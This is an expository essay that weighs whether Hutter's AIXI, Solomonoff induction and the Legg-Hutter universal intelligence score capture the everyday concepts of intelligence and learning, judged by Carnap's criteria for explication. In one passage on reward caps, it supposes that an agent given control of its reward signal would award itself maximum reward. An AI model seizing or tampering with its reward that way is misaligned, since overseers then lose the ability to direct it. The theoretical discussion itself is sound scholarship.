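# Whether AIXI and Solomonoff Induction Capture What We Mean by Intelligence and Learning

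## The everyday concepts and the formal models offered for them

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every pattern that a computer program could generate, starts with more confidence in patterns that have shorter programs, and adjusts its confidence as data arrive. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on this work in the early 2000s to create AIXI, a model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses the same kind of prediction to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter and Shane Legg then derived from AIXI a score that assigns a single number to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. AIXI has the highest possible score.

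No computer can carry out these calculations exactly, so the models are not designs for a machine, at least not directly. Much of the interest in them comes from a claim about concepts. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that their equation "formally captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense". Hutter (2012) makes a parallel claim about learning in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where he calls Solomonoff's theory an adequate foundation for machine learning and for induction, the inference from what one has observed to what one has not. But people used the words "intelligence" and "learning" long before these equations existed, and it is not obvious what an equation would have to do to capture what they meant.

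### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

People call a friend who gets an A in calculus intelligent, and they say the same of a cat that hides when somebody mentions the vet (both examples are Legg and Hutter's). Asked what the two have in common, one person may point to quick learning and another to a large stock of knowledge. Language, abstract reasoning and creativity are candidates too, and most of these are about as hard to define as intelligence itself. "Learning from experience" is just as imprecise. It covers a child who keeps away from the stove after one burn and a meteorologist who has watched forty years of storms, and ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a thermostat that adjusts its own schedule has learned anything.

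A formula cannot mean the same thing as a word this vague, so if capturing a concept required having the same meaning, no formula could capture this one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a less demanding relation, which he called explication. Explication replaces a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes in the contexts that matter. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) reconstructs the method in two stages. The first, which is informal, separates the relevant sense of the word from its other senses and gives clear cases where that sense applies and where it does not. The second introduces the new concept, with explicit rules for its use within a theory.

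Carnap's stock example is temperature. People presumably first sorted things into hot, warm and cold, then learned to compare them as warmer or colder, and much later measured them in degrees. Carnap had little evidence for the early part of this story, as *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) remarks, though later historical work fits it surprisingly well. He judged such a replacement by four criteria, and temperature does well on all of them. It is similar to the old concept, because we can use a thermometer reading in most situations where we would have said "warm" or "cold". It is more exact, because "25 degrees centigrade" has strict rules of use and "warm" has hardly any. It is fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it appears in many general laws, such as those relating temperature to the pressure and volume of a gas. The fourth criterion, simplicity, counts for least and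 helps to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

A scientific concept can be similar to an everyday one without agreeing with it in every case. Bathwater at a constant temperature may feel warmer or colder depending on where a person has just been. Carnap did not consider such disagreement a defect in the concept of temperature. He wrote that we have grown used to letting the scientific concept overrule the older one when they conflict, though we need not give up the older word. He said the same of "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with one that excludes whales, because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more in common with each other than animals that merely live in water do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers a more recent example as largely unproblematic, the definition of "planet"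 that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. Pluto lost its status as a planet under that definition, and the other eight familiar planets kept theirs.

Carnap never specified how similar a replacement must be to the original concept, and similarity is probably the criterion that philosophers dispute most. He also denied that an inexact concept has one correct replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, several explications of one concept can coexist for different purposes, and the question is always which of them serves a given purpose better. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to this tolerance in 1963. He argued that if a philosophical problem arises from a concept in ordinary use, giving rules for a different and more scientific concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem.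 Carnap replied that many of these problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a sharper concept may properly dissolve them.

Hutter lists temperature, along with sets, energy and infinity, among the once vague concepts whose formal definitions advanced a whole field, and he hopes a formal definition of intelligence will do the same. We can judge Hutter's models by Carnap's criteria. We can assess exactness and simplicity from the mathematics. Fruitfulness depends on what we can prove or build with the new concept, and similarity to the everyday concept depends on whether the new one agrees with our judgements in the cases where we are surest.

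### Programs and simplicity

The models describe the world in terms of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed, finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if their input begins with a description of it. The models use one fixed universal machine, called the reference machine. It is in effect a programming language. Any string of zeros and ones given to it as input is a program, and the program's length is its number of bits.

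The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. For a string of bits $x$,

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $U$ is the reference machine, $p$ ranges over programs and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. A string of a trillion zeros is very long and has a very low complexity, since a short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time. For a string of a trillion coin flips there is usually no such shortcut, and the best program more or less contains the whole string. A count shows why. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than $n$. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

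$K$ thus gives "simple" an exact meaning, which is that a short program produces the object. The value of $K$ depends on the reference machine, but switching to another universal machine changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one.

### Prediction with a universal prior

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a setting in which data arrive one bit at a time, and a predictor must state the probability that the next bit is a 1, given all the bits so far. This setting also covers numbers, text and camera images, because they can be encoded as bits. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence. For example, "all the bits are 1" and "each bit is the flip of a fair coin" are both hypotheses.

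Any finite set of data fits infinitely many hypotheses. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a problem of the kind found in intelligence tests, which is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everybody answers 10, on the rule that the $k$-th number is $2k$. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, but then it yields 58. Both rules fit the data, and we incline to 10 because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

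Solomonoff made a graded version of this principle the starting point for prediction. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in. A universal prior covers every hypothesis in a very broad computable class and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In the standard form, a hypothesis $\mu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Every hypothesis in the class, however complicated, gets a weight above zero, so enough data can always make it the most probable.

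A similar prior results from feeding coin flips to the reference machine as input and asking how probable it is that the output begins with a given string. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability $2^{-10}$ and a particular twenty-bit program with probability $2^{-20}$, so strings with short programs are more likely, without anyone having to add a preference for simplicity. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the whole theory this way. Its prior weights each hypothesis by the total probability of hitting any of its programs, whereas the standard prior counts only the shortest. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the random-input construction, taken over all universal machines, yields the same family of probability distributions as the weighted mixture of hypotheses, taken over all computable choices of weights.

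Solomonoff induction is prediction by Bayesian updating from a universal prior. Its probability for a string $x$ is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that the $i$-th hypothesis gives to $x$ and $w_i$ is that hypothesis's prior weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is then $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Equivalently, after every bit one multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it had given to that bit, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and lets the hypotheses vote with their new weights on the bit to come.

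For example, suppose there are only three hypotheses, with made-up prior weights: "all 1s" with a weight of 1/4, "1 and 0 in alternation, starting with 1" with 1/8, and "a fair coin" with 1/8. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The probability that the first bit is a 1 is 0.875, since two of the hypotheses predict a 1 with certainty and the coin gives it a probability of 1/2. If the first bit is a 1, the two deterministic hypotheses keep their weights and the coin's is halved, before rescaling. The probability of another 1 falls to 9/14, or about 0.64, because the alternating pattern requires a 0 next. If the second bit is also a 1, the alternating pattern is ruled out, "all 1s" holds 8/9 of the rescaled weight, and the probability of a third 1 rises to 17/18, or about 0.94.

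The full model does this with infinitely many hypotheses. If the data come from one of the computable distributions in the mixture, the model's predictions converge with probability 1 to those of the true distribution. Sterkenburg derives this from a general theorem about Bayesian mixtures that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962.

### From predicting to acting: AIXI

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts on its environment. Legg and Hutter model this with the loop that is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through reward. The agent sends an action to its environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Formally, the environment is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to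 collect as much of it as possible.

Legg and Hutter use a reward signal, which may seem a poor substitute for the goals of people and animals, because their measure must cover every kind of agent and so cannot assume that the agent understands instructions. They guide the agent with rewards, as a trainer guides a dog. The signal is always the same kind of thing, but it can depend on anything, such as winning a game, solving a puzzle or having a full battery.

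One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, while a guess of zero or two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good player notices this after some rounds and changes policy. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward.

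If the agent knew which environment it was in, decision theory would already tell it what to do: work out the expected total reward of each course of action and follow the best. AIXI is the agent that does this without such knowledge, by maximising expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Hutter gives its simplest version in one line. At cycle $k$ the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

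Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the current cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- $q$ is a program for the reference machine $U$, and it represents one candidate environment. Given a list of actions, it prints a list of observations and rewards.
- The condition under the last sum, $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m) = o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$, admits only programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed up to now and that also lead to the particular future under consideration.
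- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of such a program, which halves with each extra bit of its length.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the reward that the agent would collect in that future, from the present cycle to the last.
- Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ adds up the results for all the observations and rewards that the environment might return at that cycle, so that likelier ones count for more.
- Each later $\max$ expresses the assumption that the agent will choose the best action when that cycle comes.
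- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ picks out the present action for which the whole expression comes out largest.

All the learning happens in the last sum. When an observation contradicts a program's output, that program permanently drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs determine the predictions. The programs are deterministic, but Hutter points out that a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones, so noise needs no separate treatment.

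AIXI plans by alternating $\max$ and $\sum$. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, with the opponent's replies in place of the environment's. Another environment from Legg and Hutter's paper, a playground slide, shows why planning matters. In cycle $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in cycle $k+1$ for a reward of $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that looks one cycle ahead always rests. Over the first two cycles this earns $1/32 + 1/64$, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life, so it climbs once it has learned how the slide works.

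Fixing the possible actions and perceptions, the reference machine and the length of life $m$ fully specifies the equation. Hutter thinks this sets AIXI apart from frameworks such as Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior to the user.

### The Legg-Hutter score

AIXI is a single agent. To compare agents, Legg and Hutter needed a measure of how well any agent does across environments in general, which was also their summary of the informal definitions of intelligence they had collected from experts. For an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ be the expected total reward over the whole interaction. Total reward could be unlimited if the interaction never ends, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which it never exceeds 1. This keeps $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ between 0 and 1. They do this instead of discounting future rewards at a constant rate, the usual remedy,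 because any choice of discount factor would be arbitrary and would limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With a factor of 0.95 per cycle, for example, an agent has no reason to plan much further than 20 cycles ahead.

The Legg-Hutter score, which its inventors call universal intelligence, is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect this limit. An environment is a probability distribution and not a string of bits, so Legg and Hutter number all the environments in one long list and take $K(\mu)$ to be the complexity of the environment's number on the list. In words, the score is the agent's expected reward in every computable environment, added up with the universal prior's weights.

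AIXI attains the maximum of this score because Legg and Hutter derived the score from Hutter's earlier ordering of agents, which reflected the equations for AIXI.

A small example shows the effect of the weights. It has two agents, A and B, and only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 4 and 6 bits.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | A's expected reward | A's contribution | B's expected reward | B's contribution |
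|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| Third | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.9 | 0.0141 |
| Score | | | | about 0.264 | | about 0.195 |

B does better than A in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average, 0.77 against 0.63. A still has the higher score, because the simplest environment carries about three quarters of the total weight. Even with the full reward of 1 in both of the other environments, B would score 0.203, which is still below A's score. The actual score has infinitely many terms and the complexities are much larger, but the weights fall off at the same rate, so an environment that takes 30 bits more to describe than another gets about a billionth of the weight.

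### Why no computer can calculate them

A quantity is incomputable if no program can calculate it in finite time, however fast the computer and however large its memory. $K$ is incomputable. To see why, suppose that some program could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could then go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is greater than a million bits. This second program would probably need only a few thousand bits, yet it would print a string that, by the way we picked it, has no program of a million bits or fewer. That is a contradiction, so no program can calculate $K$.

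One can still approximate $K$ from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. But we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might stop and print the string, and no general method can determine which programs will ever stop.

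Any predictor good enough to be universal must be incomputable, whether or not it uses $K$. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's own attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a simplified version. Suppose a computable predictor's forecasts converge to the truth on every sequence that a program can generate. A program can then generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Since the predictor is computable, so is this sequence, and the predictor should converge on it. Yet it never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above one half, which contradicts the assumption. The argument applies to every computable predictor, however it weights its hypotheses.

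Solomonoff knew that his mixture over computable distributions was not itself computable. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, worked out the version that is now standard, which comes closer to being computable. It also includes programs that may stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of a next 0 and a next 1 can add up to less than one. This wider class contains a universal mixture that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never get worse. But a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities, and although estimates of the ratio converge to the right value, a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Such predictions are called limit-computable, a term Hutter also applies to AIXI.

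Even if the value of $K$ were known, AIXI's planning would make it infeasible to compute. With four possible actions and ten possible perceptions per cycle, planning fifty cycles ahead involves about $10^{80}$ possible futures. The Legg-Hutter score, $\Upsilon$, requires the complexity of infinitely many environments and the agent's expected reward in each. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer $\Upsilon$ as a definition of intelligence, not a test for it. They leave it to future tests to approximate the definition on a finite sample of environments.

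### Four views of what the models achieve

Legg and Hutter hold that the score states exactly what people were trying to express with the word "intelligence", and advocates of Solomonoff induction make much the same claim about that model and learning. Some critics ask for an independent reason to think that a model matches the everyday concept, one that does not already assume the model is right. Other critics think that the mathematics precisely describes something other than what we ordinarily mean by intelligence or learning. Others find the models worth having whether or not they match the everyday concepts. Hutter himself comes close to this view when he recommends studying the best available formal proxy for intelligence even if no definition can include every aspect of it.

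## The case that the Legg-Hutter score captures intelligence

The case for the score begins with what experts have said about intelligence in people. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy informal definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the largest collection they knew of. *Universal Intelligence*, their main paper, focuses on ten definitions by psychologists and identifies what they have in common. Legg and Hutter (2006) had already made a shorter version of the argument, based on six definitions, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*.

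### From ten definitions to one

W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, described it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. For Robert Sternberg, intelligence is skill in getting whatever you want from life, which might be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another.

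All of these definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment, situation or problem outside itself. Many also mention success or profit, which makes sense only if the individual has some goal, though the goal can vary from person to person. Words such as "learn", "adapt" and "new" imply that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

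Legg and Hutter's wording refers to goals in general, which readers have sometimes missed. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Jebari and Lundborg misquoted it and then claimed that an agent with very specialised goals could be superintelligent with regard to those goals. Under the original wording, an agent that achieves only its own narrow goals does not count as highly intelligent, however well it achieves them.

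Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they thought these took a similar perspective, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. Their responses to experts who said something different are more telling. A statement by Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 experts, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that people use these abilities to achieve goals. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones produce it, since a machine might do well through capacities that humans lack. They say Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, only moves the problem, because somebody must then define abstract thinking. Another psychologist included "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent.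 For them, knowledge counts only if the agent can use it for something.

H. Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is harder to accommodate. It suggests that a young child may be more intelligent than an adult, because children learn fast, although the adult can do far more. Legg and Hutter see this as a disagreement about time. Solving a difficult problem at once depends mostly on experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since blind trial and error can succeed given enough time. They conclude that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. They build this into the equation by capping total reward. An environment gives at most one unit of reward, and in many environments a slow learner misses most of it.

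### From words to symbols

Nearly every part of the equation $\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ corresponds to a phrase in the working definition.

| Words in the definition | Term in the equation | Formal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "an agent" | $\pi$ | A probability for each action, given everything that has happened so far |
| "ability to achieve" | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ | The agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$ |
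| "goals" | No symbol of its own | Each environment contains a goal, because it determines when rewards arrive |
| "a wide range of environments" | The sum over $E$ | Every computable environment with a total reward of at most 1 |
| None | $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | A weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity |

The definition of $\pi$ places no condition on the agent's inner workings. The agent could be an algorithm, an incomputable function or, in Legg and Hutter's example, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Legg and Hutter use a reward signal partly because an agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal.

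Legg and Hutter wanted the set $E$ to include as wide a range of environments as they could reasonably get. They could not admit every probability distribution, because there are uncountably many and most have no finite description. No computer could run a test in an environment without a finite description, and there would usually be little structure in it for an agent to learn. They therefore required the distribution to be computable, which still allows environments that behave randomly. For example, a program can easily compute that each flip of a fair coin is heads with probability one half, even though it cannot predict the flips.

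### Why simpler environments count for more

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the only term with no counterpart in the working definition. The weights must be unequal, since infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. They must also favour simple environments to some extent. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, so any weights with a finite total must place nearly all of it below some level of complexity. But this doesn't determine where that level lies or how the weights behave below it. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor to settle both.

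Legg and Hutter say that people generally regard following Occam's razor as intelligent, and that intelligence tests already reward it. In Raven's progressive matrices, which psychologists often use when they worry about cultural or language bias, the candidate sees a short series of shapes and picks the shape that comes next. The correct answer is the one that follows the simplest pattern.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which the intelligent choice fails. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the player is shot for it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely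 to succeed given what the player knew. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for applying Occam's razor, and that giving simple environments more weight achieves this. Whether yes was more likely to succeed depends on how common such traps are, and their weighting makes it so by treating the simple pattern as more probable than one with an exception.

A complex environment can be easy. Suppose a very intricate world gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including doing nothing, yet this world gets a low weight in the score because it takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter accept this result. They argue that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment, and that a hypothesis in their sense has to model the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

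As for the rate, they call it natural to halve the weight with each bit because a bit has two possible values.

### How the score orders simple agents

Nobody can calculate the score, but it is sometimes possible to argue that one agent must score higher than another. Legg and Hutter do this for a handful of agents and compare the results with what most people would say about those agents.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It exploits no regularities, so it earns little except in environments that reward almost any behavior. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter think this is right. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep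 Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

Legg and Hutter place a very basic learner above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments have some structure that this learner can use. But it cannot handle a game that rewards only the opposite of the player's last action, because its table does not record its own previous action. A second learner, whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn to alternate. A third also estimates rewards two cycles ahead instead of one, so it climbs a playground slide that the other two climb only by chance. Each of these learners scores higher than the one before, according to Legg and Hutter, and AIXI scores highest of all.

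This order agrees with common sense, which gives the score some of the similarity that Carnap asked of an explication. But the arguments for the order are informal, and some are open to doubt. In the alternation game, a random agent switches half the time and can expect half of the available reward. The basic learner tends to repeat whatever action has been rewarded so far, so it probably gets less. It therefore ranks above the random agent only if other environments outweigh those like this one, which Legg and Hutter regard as clear but do not prove. The more elaborate tables also take longer to fill, and an agent can lose reward during the delay.

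The examples also cover a narrow range of agents. The three learners are easy to compare because each is a more general version of the one before. Legg and Hutter say it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They do not know where humans would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they allow that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

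### Narrower kinds of intelligence

People also speak of musical intelligence, or describe someone as good with numbers but hopeless with people. Legg and Hutter's framework can represent these differences because almost any game, problem or test can be expressed as an environment. An agent with a narrow talent earns high reward in some subset of $E$, and the full score adds up the results over all of $E$. Legg and Hutter therefore don't have to list the kinds of intelligence or decide how much each matters, which they think is where rival proposals run into trouble. One rival defines intelligence as excelling at all established tests of human intelligence. They object that a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions might do fairly well on those tests and be almost useless at anything else.

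Sequence prediction is the clearest example of a subset. In what Legg and Hutter call a passive environment, the agent's actions do not affect what happens next, as when a candidate continues a series of letters in an intelligence test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of such problems, whose difficulty is measured by a computable variant of $K$. One of the easier problems is to continue a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter regard their score as the generalisation of this test to environments where actions have consequences.

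Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, suggests restricting the measure to particular classes of problems and comparing the results with the performance measures already used for each class. Agreement would be evidence that the general score includes the narrower ones. He leaves this as future work, and also asks whether the measure might be too general. He thinks it plausible that AIXI has most of the properties an intelligent agent should have, including creativity, language processing and analogy-making, but he lists these as topics for mathematical investigation. AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor if its hypotheses include only passive environments. With its usual, wider set of hypotheses the two differ, and Hutter leaves open whether AIXI predicts as well.

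### Objections and replies

Legg and Hutter met two opposite complaints when they presented the equation at conferences. Some listeners thought it was obviously wrong but could not explain why. Others thought it was obviously right and already well known, since it amounts to reinforcement learning with Occam's razor added. Legg and Hutter grant that the equation follows quite easily for anyone who already accepts reinforcement learning as the most general description of artificial intelligence. To persuade everyone else, they argue that it is derived from expert definitions, that it ranks simple agents sensibly, and that it is connected to AIXI, whose optimality theorems indicate how capable a high-scoring agent would be. Critics call this last argument circular, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from AIXI.

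**The score is incomputable.** Legg and Hutter defend offering a definition rather than a test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Under the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. No program can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run many statistical tests instead. But if "random" meant passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define a concept in its strongest form and accept that tests only approximate it. For a practical test of their score, they suggest replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time.

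The comparison with Martin-Löf randomness supports the distinction between definitions and tests better than it supports Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Mathematicians trust Martin-Löf's definition partly because two quite different criteria, passing every effective statistical test and resisting compression, describe exactly the same sequences. Legg and Hutter have no second definition, developed from a different idea, that leads to the same score.

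Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, argue that David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because they weight environments unequally. They allow that a more general theorem might limit the score of every computable agent, although they know of none. They add that if there were such a limit and people scored above it, human beings would have to contain some incomputable element.

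**A high score does not require understanding or consciousness.** The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle's "Chinese room" similarly gives all the right answers and understands nothing. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent with a high score runs on a clever algorithm or on such a table, because it can solve a huge range of problems either way. If understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, the score already reflects it. If it makes no measurable difference, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will likewise.

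This position is coherent, but it changes the question. Block's example is troubling because many people hesitate to call the table intelligent, and Legg and Hutter do not try to show that the hesitation is a mistake. They appeal to what they want a machine to do. In Carnap's terms, they give up some similarity to the ordinary concept for fruitfulness. An explication may do that, but claiming that the equation is a fruitful explication is weaker than claiming that it states what people meant by "intelligence".

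**Several AI researchers include efficient use of limited resources in their definitions of intelligence.** Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources. It is wrong if some new kind of computer could remove the limits, because they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor do we normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because it did so with a smaller brain. Pei Wang, whose own definition would be wrong by this argument, replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that working with insufficient knowledge and resources is a defining feature of intelligence.

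$E$ contains only computable environments, so it would leave out the environment that matters most, the physical universe, if that turned out not to be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics requires an incomputable process. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks but can't compute anything a Turing machine couldn't compute eventually. Even if physics has an incomputable part, computable approximations work extremely well for everything studied so far, so an agent with a high score would most likely still cope.

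The cap on total reward raises a different difficulty, since nothing guarantees that rewards in the universe will stay within it. Legg and Hutter say that, strictly speaking, the universe does not give rewards. When a person touches something hot, their own body interprets the event and produces the pain. The most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards within the cap. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. They would not put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs.

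### What Legg and Hutter concede

Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, and that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

Hutter also became more guarded about AIXI. *Universal Intelligence* presents it as an agent that converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. Two years later Hutter wrote that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking" and that, unlike for induction, "victory cannot be claimed yet". He had proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard is easy to meet, because an agent need only outperform all others in a single environment. He had also proved that a variant of AIXI is self-optimising,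 which means that its average reward approaches the best possible over time if some single agent can achieve this in every environment in the class. Hutter sees the main difficulty as finding a standard of optimality that is strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still meet. A predictor can usually recover from a wrong guess with the next one, but an agent may do something irreversible before it has learned to avoid it, so no agent can match one that knew the environment from the start.

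Another gap appears when two AIXI agents play a game, because each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so neither agent's hypotheses include its opponent, and various theorems about AIXI no longer apply. Hutter considers the general form of this difficulty the most important fundamental problem in game theory, and thinks a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

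He mentions that one easy way to resolve the problem of optimality is to regard AIXI as optimal by construction, since it maximises expected reward under its own prior. The theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows its environment would then measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge, rather than prove that AIXI is optimal. On this reading, AIXI's top score is no further evidence that the scale measures intelligence, so the case has to rest on the scale's derivation from expert definitions and its ordering of simple agents.

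## The demand for a link that is not circular

Suppose somebody defines a person's wisdom as their height in centimetres. It follows that the tallest person alive is the wisest. The proof is valid, but it is only about height. To learn anything about wisdom from it, we would need some reason, independent of the definition, to think that wisdom and height go together.

The theorems about AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score concern programs, probabilities and rewards, so they too need something to connect them to intelligence. Legg and Hutter have far more to offer here than our height theorist, but much of it may already depend on the model. Critics suspect circularity both in AIXI's position at the top of the scale and in the fit between the equation and the sentence that sums up the experts' definitions. They are right about the first, which is fairly harmless, but only partly right about the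 second, which matters more.

### AIXI and its own scale

Because Legg and Hutter derived the score from AIXI, AIXI had first place before anyone ranked a single agent. The algebra takes one line. The expected reward under a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of the expected rewards in each of them, so

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. "AIXI has the highest score" therefore amounts to "the agent with the highest $V_{\xi}$ has the highest $V_{\xi}$". As Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, put it, AIXI comes first "per definition".

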